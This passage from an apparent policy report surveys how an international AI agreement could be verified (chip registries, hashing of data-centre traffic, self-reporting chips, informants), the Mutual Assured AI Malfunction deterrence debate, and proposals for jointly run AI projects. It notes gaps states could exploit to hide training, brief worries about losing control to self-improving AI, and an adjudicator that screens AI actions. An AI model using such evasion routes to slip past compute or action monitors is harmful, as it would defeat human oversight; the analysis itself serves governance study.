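The device would also remove places where an operator could hide a message, such as the exact timing of the data. But it is designed to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, and it wouldn't directly prevent the work. A state could train a forbidden model, keep the weights inside, and start using them the day it openly left the agreement. Guards would also have to make sure nobody carried a disk out.

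Power sensors might detect secret training. If the chips used more electricity than the declared work required, or if that work seemed oddly slow, inspectors would ask why. But at a site with 100,000 chips, a measurement error of 1% could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

Inspectors could see more if they also recorded the data that chips exchange with each other. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest version of this would require companies to redesign the hardware around the chips.

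### Chips that report on themselves

Many chips already have a feature called secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could keep a signed record of every model the chip trained. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing each other the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests.

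These features would give the most detailed view of what a chip does, but they have a poor security record. In 2020 researchers broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities found in such Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. A government could put far more effort into an attack and might have influence over the factory. Companies usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

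In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a small, separate processor to monitor the AI chip, with a tamper-resistant enclosure protecting both. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), outsiders could audit the processor's design, and governments could update the rules it checks. The processor could also enforce a limit, for instance by slowing the AI chip down unless a fresh licence arrived.

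A chip that needs a licence to run is useful against hidden sites, because it can be controlled even if nobody knows where it is. But whoever issues the licences could also use them as a weapon, shutting down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. With only two powers, requiring both to approve a shutdown would let the cheat veto it, while requiring both to approve continued operation would let either switch off the other's chips.

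### Informants and spies

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. For a team of 20, it would be 18%. The 1% is invented, and a government would choose loyal people for such a project, but the calculation shows how a violation could become less likely to be reported as AI does more of the research and fewer people are involved.

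Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors meet employees regularly and in person, so that an employee with something to report wouldn't attract suspicion by arranging a meeting. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would protect trade secrets. Employees who don't mean to reveal a violation can still do so if their accounts conflict. Interviews can be used to check for all four kinds of violation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

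A ban on research would depend on them even more, because an important idea may need few chips to test. Inspectors could also check the training runs they are allowed to see for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing such detection techniques could help people evade them.

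The great advantage of ordinary intelligence work is that it doesn't need the other side's consent. Spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers could reveal a hidden site, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors. But a government may not want to publish evidence that exposes its source, and other countries would then have to take its word. Smaller states could still be somewhat reassured by the rivalry, since the United States and China each have a strong reason to catch the other cheating.

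### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that monitoring under an arms control agreement must reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a serious military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base has no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. If every level of inspection is either too weak or too revealing, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one.

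In their model, one state might arm in secret while the other watches. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, an agreement can work without inspectors if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

In this formula, λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that spies detect it if it hasn't succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. G is what success is worth to the cheat, compared with what it would get if the agreement collapsed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

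With λ at 10%, S at 20, G at 100 and k at 1, the agreement works if spies detect at least 39% of such efforts. If they detect only 20%, the agreement needs inspectors. But the inspectors may learn so much that the watching state would do better by attacking, in which case the agreement also fails.

Inspections can give a rival information to use against the inspected country, and Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods of history. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared they would expose its weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that time covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered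 only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

Compliance looks hard to check for AI. An inspector might see code and weights that a rival would want to copy, and a rival could use a registry of data centres as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That is only partly reassuring, because data centres, unlike missile silos, are not built to survive an attack.

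Several designs try to avoid the problem by checking a computation without showing it to the inspector. One uses the hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose. Their device would also split the light in the optical fibre so that the operator could see everything the inspector received, and neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. Baker and colleagues describe a small, jointly guarded data centre for running the tests. The inspecting side would supply the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected side would control the room and its connections, so that little more than "pass" or "fail" could get out.

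If such designs work, they could make inspecting a known data centre much less dangerous for its owner, but they would not help inspectors find a hidden one. To learn whether a military compound contains 10,000 undeclared chips, someone may have to go in and look, and encryption cannot stop that person from seeing whatever else is there. Coe and Vaynman's problem is therefore likely to be worst for hidden sites. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because governments would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement.

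### What is ready

Most methods available now rely on people, buildings and satellites. Many of the technical methods exist only as designs. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around them until researchers had made substantial progress.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Satellites and ordinary intelligence | In use |
| On-site inspection | Possible now, but needs many inspectors |
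| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible within about a year |
| Chip registry with random return requests | Possible within about a year for exported chips |
| Location checks by signal delay | A basic version has worked on H100s; wider use possible in about a year |
| Hashing of data-centre traffic | A design; a small team might build a demonstration device in a few months |
| Power sensors and recording of data between chips | Unsolved technical problems |
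| Chips that record or limit their own use | Basic features on sale; versions secure against a hostile state are probably years away |

The one-year estimates cover technical and administrative work, mostly under American export rules, but not the time two rival governments would need to agree on the details. Political support could speed up some of that work. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. No such timetable exists for the extra processor and sealed enclosure, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls conceptual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that inspectors can visit a data centre today, but that the strictest proposed audits, which include taking sample chips apart and monitoring continuously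 for deception, aren't yet feasible.

An agreement that took effect in 2027 would need inspectors living at the largest data centres, and would depend on informants and intelligence agencies to find hidden ones. How well this worked would depend on the agreement's compute limit. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, but would have to run for nearly ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give suppliers, neighbours and staff more time to reveal it.

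For known chips whose use governments can't yet check, a crude option is to have the owner switch them off. Inspectors would then only have to confirm that the chips stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because a data centre's operator can cut the power to all its chips from one point. The shutdown would be expensive for the owner, which would give companies a strong reason to pay for better verification methods.

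## Could the threat of sabotage hold rivals back?

Governments can't yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing, so some strategists would rely on deterrence as well as inspection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state that tries to dominate others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, and that this expectation can deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that restrained the nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who wrote with Kissinger, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI and now leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

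### Why a state would attack a rival's project

If an American company set thousands of AI systems to design their own successors, with nobody directing the work, China would be in danger whether or not the company kept control of the result. Losing control would endanger China as much as everyone else, while keeping it might soon give the United States weapons that China couldn't resist. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project without waiting to find out whether the company would keep control. An American government would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

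The strength of this motive depends on what superintelligence could do. With what Hendrycks and colleagues call "subnuclear dominance", a country could, for example, wreck its rivals' power grids but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it would no longer have to fear those weapons, perhaps because it could find every hidden submarine or shoot down any missile. They cite two precedents for wanting to attack a rival before it gains such an advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. But neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built their arsenals, so the precedents are better evidence that people consider such attacks than that governments carry them out.

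The possible responses escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical strikes on data centres or their power stations, and finally to wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but that a victim could do little to prevent them. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building the largest ones deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still do damage. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI powers.

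Recent events support the claim about physical vulnerability. On 1 March 2026 Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). The attacks caused regional outages, which shows that cheap weapons can disable very expensive buildings. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. However, the Emirates have no nuclear weapons, and an attacker would have to weigh the risks differently before striking a site in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

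### Making the standoff stable

Nuclear deterrence needed maintenance, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same of MAIM. They recommend several steps:

- Each side explains in advance how it would escalate, so that a limited attack doesn't look like the start of a war.
- Governments develop better ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that they don't have to use missiles.
- Companies build the largest data centres far from cities.
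- The powers agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.
- Inspections distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves consumers. AI inspectors might one day report whether a site complies without revealing anything else.

Deterrence, one of three parts of their strategy, is aimed at great powers, whose leaders have a lot to lose. Terrorists are harder to deter, so the second part, nonproliferation, is meant to keep dangerous AI away from them by tracking chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models. The third part is competitiveness, in which a country makes its own chips and drones and adopts AI widely to stay strong while the standoff lasts.

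These aims partly conflict. A laboratory that protects its weights against criminals also becomes harder for a foreign government to spy on, and stealing weights is one of the steps on the ladder. Security could in theory keep out a gang and still let in an intelligence agency, but it is hard to imagine a government asking its companies to aim for that, especially when some gangs work for governments.

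### Seeing the project in time

To deter a project, a government must detect it in time and must already have told its owner which line not to cross. It also needs the means to stop the project, a credible willingness to use them, and a way to keep the conflict from spreading. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) applies a similar checklist and concludes that MAIM is unlikely to be effective or stable.

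AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, focuses on the first requirement. Satellites can find large data centres, but the number of chips doesn't show how close a country is to superintelligence, because a better algorithm might matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model that cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

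A government can make two mistakes. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for dominance, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and end up at China's mercy. The second mistake seems so much worse that a frightened government may attack on weak evidence. Its rival knows this and may decide to attack first.

Invented figures can illustrate how often such a government would hit the wrong target. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a bid for dominance, and spies raise the alarm over 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of the alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would attack about two harmless projects for each dangerous one.

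Arnold also points out that progress may come too fast for spies to follow, and that development takes place in many laboratories, at least a dozen of them in the United States. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up. Both sides would have reason to spread false information to make themselves look further behind. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, though many of them publish their models' weights. The two countries might therefore be unequally vulnerable, which is a problem for a scheme that depends on mutual vulnerability.

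Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to help with this problem, because a state that fears an attack may accept inspections to avoid one. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it needs the inspections before the threat will work. It could instead threaten something visible, such as assets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in, but states tend to resist such blackmail.

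### Drawing a line

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is fully automated AI research, carried out by thousands of AI systems at once. He expects such a project to take months and to be visible enough for a rival to disrupt. The example is sensible because this activity is the most likely to turn a small lead into a large one.

But companies approach the line gradually. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and no rival has treated this as a cause for war. If Claude's share keeps rising, and people then stop choosing some of the experiments, it will be hard to say when Anthropic crossed the line. MIRI compares this with "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes what it wants in steps too small to fight over.

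The line also comes very late. A rival that waited until thousands of automated researchers were at work might have little time to find out and respond. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centres, both of which outsiders can monitor. But that line would prevent a lot of useful AI work as well as dangerous work, and every frontier developer has already crossed it.

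### Stopping the project

Sabotage may only cause delay. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a version saved before the damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the war games on superintelligence that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them. MIRI acknowledges that this is a small sample.

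Even if sabotage works, the threat of it may give a state little reason to hold back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) observed in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

In the earlier worked example, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, mutual restraint is worth 40 to each power, and racing against a restrained rival is worth 70. If successful sabotage only returns the racer to 40, racing is worth trying unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If the sabotaged racer also loses 10, perhaps from ruined equipment, sabotage must succeed more than 75% of the time to deter racing. If that extra loss is 90, a success rate above 25% is enough.

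An unreliable saboteur can therefore deter a rival only by threatening to do much more than stop the project. MIRI describes this as a move from denial, which makes an action fail, to punishment, which makes whoever took the action regret it even if it succeeds. Strategists often consider punishment less stable than denial. The upper steps of the ladder, where states threaten things other than AI, involve punishment, and these are the steps Hendrycks and colleagues most hope to avoid.

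### Would anyone carry out the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would dare to attack. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination later than nuclear war now. Training an AI model is also normal business at present, so a country that fired missiles at a data centre to stop it would look like the aggressor.

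The threat's credibility depends largely on what leaders believe about AI. In the worked example, a state that holds back while its rival races has an expected payoff of −65. If sabotage would either restore mutual restraint or start a war as bad as a catastrophe (−200), the state should attack when it thinks the risk of war is below about 44%. But if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the rival's project threatens it, it should attack only when the risk of war is below about 4%. A government that regards superintelligence as science fiction won't take that risk, and its threat won't be credible because its rival will know this.

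In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney gives odds of about 70% to a premise that depends on China's awareness of the stakes. Delaney also gives a reason the stakes might be lower than MAIM assumes. A country can keep its nuclear command systems off the internet, and an attempt to disable all its missiles would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. If so, superintelligence might not bring a strategic monopoly, and rivals would have less reason to risk a war over it.

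A report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, discusses what Washington might do in the reverse case, if China were about to reach artificial general intelligence first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. The headline overstates the case for bombing, which Stokes calls the final and most dangerous option.

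Escalation would be hard to control even if both sides wanted to control it. If a cyberattack on a data centre's power station also blacked out a nearby hospital, the attacker might see the operation as limited while the victim saw it as an attack on civilians. Building data centres in remote places would reduce that danger, but it wouldn't help with premature attacks prompted by poor intelligence, which Rehman and colleagues also warned about.

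### The reply to the critics

Hendrycks and Khoja answered all these critics in September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Their reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had published Arnold's criticism a month earlier.

Hendrycks and Khoja deal best with the comparison to nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney had listed seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as weapons that survive a first strike and certainty about who attacked, and found that MAIM lacked most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on disrupting a dangerous project before it succeeds, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme, rather than on retaliation. Rivals therefore don't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the developer doesn't have to know who would sabotage it, as long as it expects somebody to. This answers several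 of the seven points. But Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its case is weak evidence that anyone would do the same to America or China.

The point about attribution also conflicts with another part of the reply. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talks fail, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. This works only if the rival realises it was attacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends covert sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which hides the attack. If the rival mistakes the attack for a software fault, that may avoid a diplomatic crisis, but the rival won't know it has crossed a line.

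Wildeford and Delaney also noted that China trails America by only months, so neither country may get far enough ahead to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming advantage. That is a good answer if such research accelerates as much as they expect. They add that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so the agencies don't need to be convinced about superintelligence first. This explains how a government would have the means to attack, but a president or party leader would still have to decide to use them. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the norm against attacking data centres to change as officials understand the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

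Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider them self-defence, because the state that seeks total dominance is the one coercing others. This argument is persuasive when the target really is seeking dominance, but it doesn't justify attacking a harmless project. A country racing for superintelligence will probably also claim to be defending itself.

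Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reply that the race itself creates the dangers of mistaken attacks and poor visibility, and that MAIM's inspections and agreed escalation ladder would reduce them. They are right that states would be tempted to attack even if nobody had named the idea. But this reply doesn't answer Arnold's objection, because the inspections that would improve visibility don't exist yet. An openly declared policy of sabotage might also make governments readier to attack before those inspections are in place.

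They largely concede RAND's point that a determined state might race anyway, but think MAIM would still be useful because that state would have to spend money on protecting its project and might choose less risky methods. If it refused all talks and fortified its data centres, others would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". They doubt that any state would go that far. This is a reasonable case that MAIM could slow a rival down, but it is weaker than the original claim that states would hold back because they expected to fail.

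Finally, Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in most forecasts, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. The cyberattack example shows that a vague line can deter, but outsiders would notice a national blackout and might not notice a laboratory automating its last few research jobs.

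### What Wang wrote in November 2026

Wang returned to the subject in an essay on X on 22 November 2026. In the essay, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he says it is hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He rejects a "handover" of society to AI and says that avoiding one will probably require the whole industry to change course. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, he expects models to automate AI research, which he considers much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. In a post the next day, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants all laboratories to use most of their compute for serving customers rather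 than for recursive self-improvement.

Neither sabotage nor MAIM appears in these accounts, so they don't show whether Wang still supports the 2025 proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that automating AI research at full speed would likely lead to a loss of control. But if Wang's forecast is right, companies are now close to doing what Hendrycks wanted to make a red line, and no such line appears in the American and Chinese governments' public accounts of their talks.

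### A substitute for agreement or a route to one?

In its simplest form, MAIM is a substitute for agreement. Each power only has to recognise that its rivals can wreck its project. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because nobody could verify it and armies want the abilities it would forbid. They think states will break treaties that have no threat of force behind them.

The more stable form depends on agreements, including a promise not to fortify data centres, a shared understanding of the ladder, and inspections. Joint off-switches might come later. Some plans for jointly run AI projects would also put shared compute under a similar threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that states won't open their data centres to foreigners without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage would provide one. They present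 the standoff as a way to gain some years until better verification is ready.

But fear can also make states more secretive. Iraq, for example, obstructed UN inspectors partly because it feared how the United States would use what they learned. Inspectors who see how a data centre is cooled and guarded learn how to disable it, so a country whose rival has announced a policy of sabotage has a strong reason to keep them out. Inspections designed to reveal only whether a site complies would help, though most of these are still just proposals.

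Supporters of a treaty don't reject force either. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI allows members to attack a project that breaks the rules, and MIRI praises *Superintelligence Strategy* for recognising that states won't remain passive. The main difference is that under the draft, governments agree on a limit before they enforce it, so a country can know what would provoke an attack. Under MAIM, each power starts by deciding for itself what it finds intolerable. That makes misunderstandings more likely, but it lets a government start without anyone else's consent.

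Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed less threatening strategies. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Mueller, with Frelinger, proposes a rideout strategy that would make the AI industry better able to withstand shocks. That is difficult to combine with MAIM, which depends on each side's AI projects staying vulnerable. Chessen (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, also for RAND, lists deterrence as one of seven basic strategies, all of which depend on unresolved assumptions, and advises the United States not to commit to one too early.

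MAIM could also undermine the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September. A country that reported losing control of a powerful system, even briefly, would be telling its rival that the project was dangerous enough to sabotage. Unless the two governments agree not to treat an honest report as grounds for an attack, each has a reason to hide the accidents the other most needs to know about.

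## How would a jointly run AI project work?

A government that fears a rival's AI project can threaten the project or ask for a share in it. The closest precedent for joint control is a 1946 American offer to put nuclear technology under international ownership.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American government formed a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world could control atomic energy. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its expert advisers. The committee's report, published in March, concluded that inspectors couldn't police national nuclear industries well enough. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium from the mine onwards and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Once these controls were in place, the United States would give up its bombs.

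International ownership makes cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may run enrichment plants, any plant run by a government is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for. The report also proposed spreading the plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory wouldn't gain a monopoly.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June, told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history, the original report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added penalties for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union replied within days that countries should first ban and destroy nuclear weapons. The American plan would have required Moscow to admit inspectors while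 America still had the bomb, and the Soviet proposal would have required Washington to scrap its bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet programme.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. The two powers had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it had. Governments later settled for weaker arrangements, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. The history is consistent with this, but Zaidi and Dafoe warn that it is only one case and that a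 single large shock could have changed the outcome. The episode also shows that a radical plan can become the official policy of the country with the most to lose from it.

Joint control would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, partly because companies already own and sell AI. Countries would also always have a reason to keep better AI for themselves. Extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar point at which further advances in AI would add little.

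### A joint American and Chinese laboratory

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments merge a leading laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into the joint lab, which would recruit the best researchers from both countries. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two countries would split the computing power for running models about equally, because the best model is little use to a country that can run only a few copies of it.

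Goldstein and Salib argue that countries could share advanced AI because copying a model costs almost nothing. A country that shares a model's weights still has them, unlike a country that gives away a missile. If the leader always shared, neither country could win the race, so neither would have a reason to race or to attack a rival that was about to win. They prefer sharing to disarmament because countries that give up advanced AI also give up the cures it might find, whereas countries that scrap missiles can spend the money on hospitals.

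A promise to share models wouldn't be credible on its own, since either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one. The joint laboratory is meant to solve this by being the best in the world. As long as it is, each country knows that the model it receives is at the frontier.

If the United States' 16-fold lead in compute also held for the chips that run models, an equal split would require it to hand over about 47% of its share. That would reverse a policy that Washington tightened again in November.

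The laboratory might also have to race other developers. Goldstein and Salib expect it to be more careful than rivals would be, but their plan doesn't stop Google, Anthropic or Alibaba from competing with it. If it slowed down for safety tests, one of them could overtake it, and the arrangement would lose the guarantee it depends on. Equal models also wouldn't end the rivalry between the two governments, which could still compete over how quickly they put the same model in charge of factories and weapons.

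### MAGIC and a "CERN for AI"

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes banning competitors to the joint project. Member countries would outlaw training runs above a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere except at one highly secure site. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore and cut off from the internet. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones, and would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. Every member would share in the results, beginning with scientific discoveries such as medicines. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them.

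Any state could join, but only vetted experts would see the most sensitive research. So most members would give up frontier AI of their own in return for the products of a laboratory whose work they couldn't inspect. *Taking control* (2023), which makes the same proposal, says MAGIC would bring "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI. Whether it would depends on who votes on what, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rules. They also leave aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban.

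People often call such plans a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Each CERN member has one vote on its council, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an example of keeping unique equipment in one place. But CERN doesn't need a law against building a second Large Hadron Collider, because building one wouldn't be profitable, whereas several companies are already building what MAGIC would forbid. Applying CERN's publication rule to the weights of a dangerous model would also be disastrous.

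The comparison works better for safety research that everyone should be able to use. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes modeling this work on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which American and Soviet scientists shared during the Cold War. An institute like that wouldn't need to own a frontier model, so it would require much less of either government, but it also wouldn't remove the reason to race.

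### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, models a joint AI project on Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 and built the first global satellite communications network. The network had reached every continent by 1969. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, explain that the United States could have built it alone but wanted allies and a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. In return for this control, it promised to renegotiate later, and in 1973 the new terms capped its share at 40%.

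Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The founders would contract AI development out to one or more companies and ban other frontier training. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that obey the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy shares, but without votes.

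Washington could decide most matters alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over the two-thirds required. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes and one of them disagreed, the others would need votes from later members to reach two-thirds.

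China could join later. But even if it bought all the shares on offer, it would have about a quarter of the votes, less than the third it would need to block a major decision. American allies would jointly control the project, with China as an investor. Forethought left China out of the founding group because it presumed that the United States would refuse, and it admits that a project without China could lead to racing or conflict.

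The project would also fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to get well ahead of everyone else. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for more control over when to stop. MAGIC's founders would make the opposite choice.

Forethought argues that the US government might accept limits because allies would bring money, researchers and chipmaking equipment, and could threaten to withhold that equipment. Forethought concedes that such threats seem implausible now, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed a rival was about to build AGI.

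### Pooled chips

Another proposal would pool compute instead of creating a single research project. An international body would gather most frontier chips at a few remote sites, develop models there and let members run them for approved purposes. It would borrow its structure from the European Coal and Steel Community, which from 1952 put the coal and steel of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority. The threat of sabotage would be built into the project, since a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off, and as a last resort a state could bomb a site.

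| | Joint US-China laboratory | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Compute pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two | Any state | Nine founders, then others | Any state |
| Chips | Those for running models split about equally | One neutral site | Half in America, half in other founding countries | A few remote sites |
| Weights | A version for each country | Kept at the site | Encrypted, with a part for each founder | Kept by the body |
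| Votes | Not specified | Not specified | 52% American; two-thirds for major decisions | Strong executive; a minority can halt work |
| Gains | Each country uses its own version | Shared among members | Profits by investment, with some for non-members | Quotas for using the models |
| Outsiders | Not specified | No advanced chips | Benefits if they stay below 10²⁷ FLOP; otherwise no trade in AI | Pressure to join |

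None of the plans sets out how a member would leave, though Forethought would replace its plan's terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. A break-up would do the least damage under the joint laboratory plan, because each country would keep a copy of the model and its half of the chips. In the other designs, the country hosting the data centres could seize them. Forethought would guard against this with kill switches and by encrypting the weights so that unlocking them required six of the nine founders. But a chip normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so the encryption would protect the weights least while the model was in use.

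### A referee inside every machine

Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who wrote with Kissinger, proposes that the US and China share a "trust adjudicator", a smaller project than a joint laboratory. Both countries would build this program into all their AI products, where it would check each action before the machine carried it out and block any that failed a test of safety and ethics. Thomas Friedman, who describes the proposal in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a 2025 New York Times column, says he wouldn't want an artificial hip with Chinese AI in his body without such a safeguard. Mundie fears that if countries can only ban what they distrust, trade in anything that contains AI will collapse.

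MacFie, in *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, quotes a more technical description, in which the adjudicator is a wrapper around an existing model. The wrapper sees the model's input and proposed output, and either signs the output or doesn't. Presumably other machines would refuse unsigned instructions, since otherwise the signature would be pointless.

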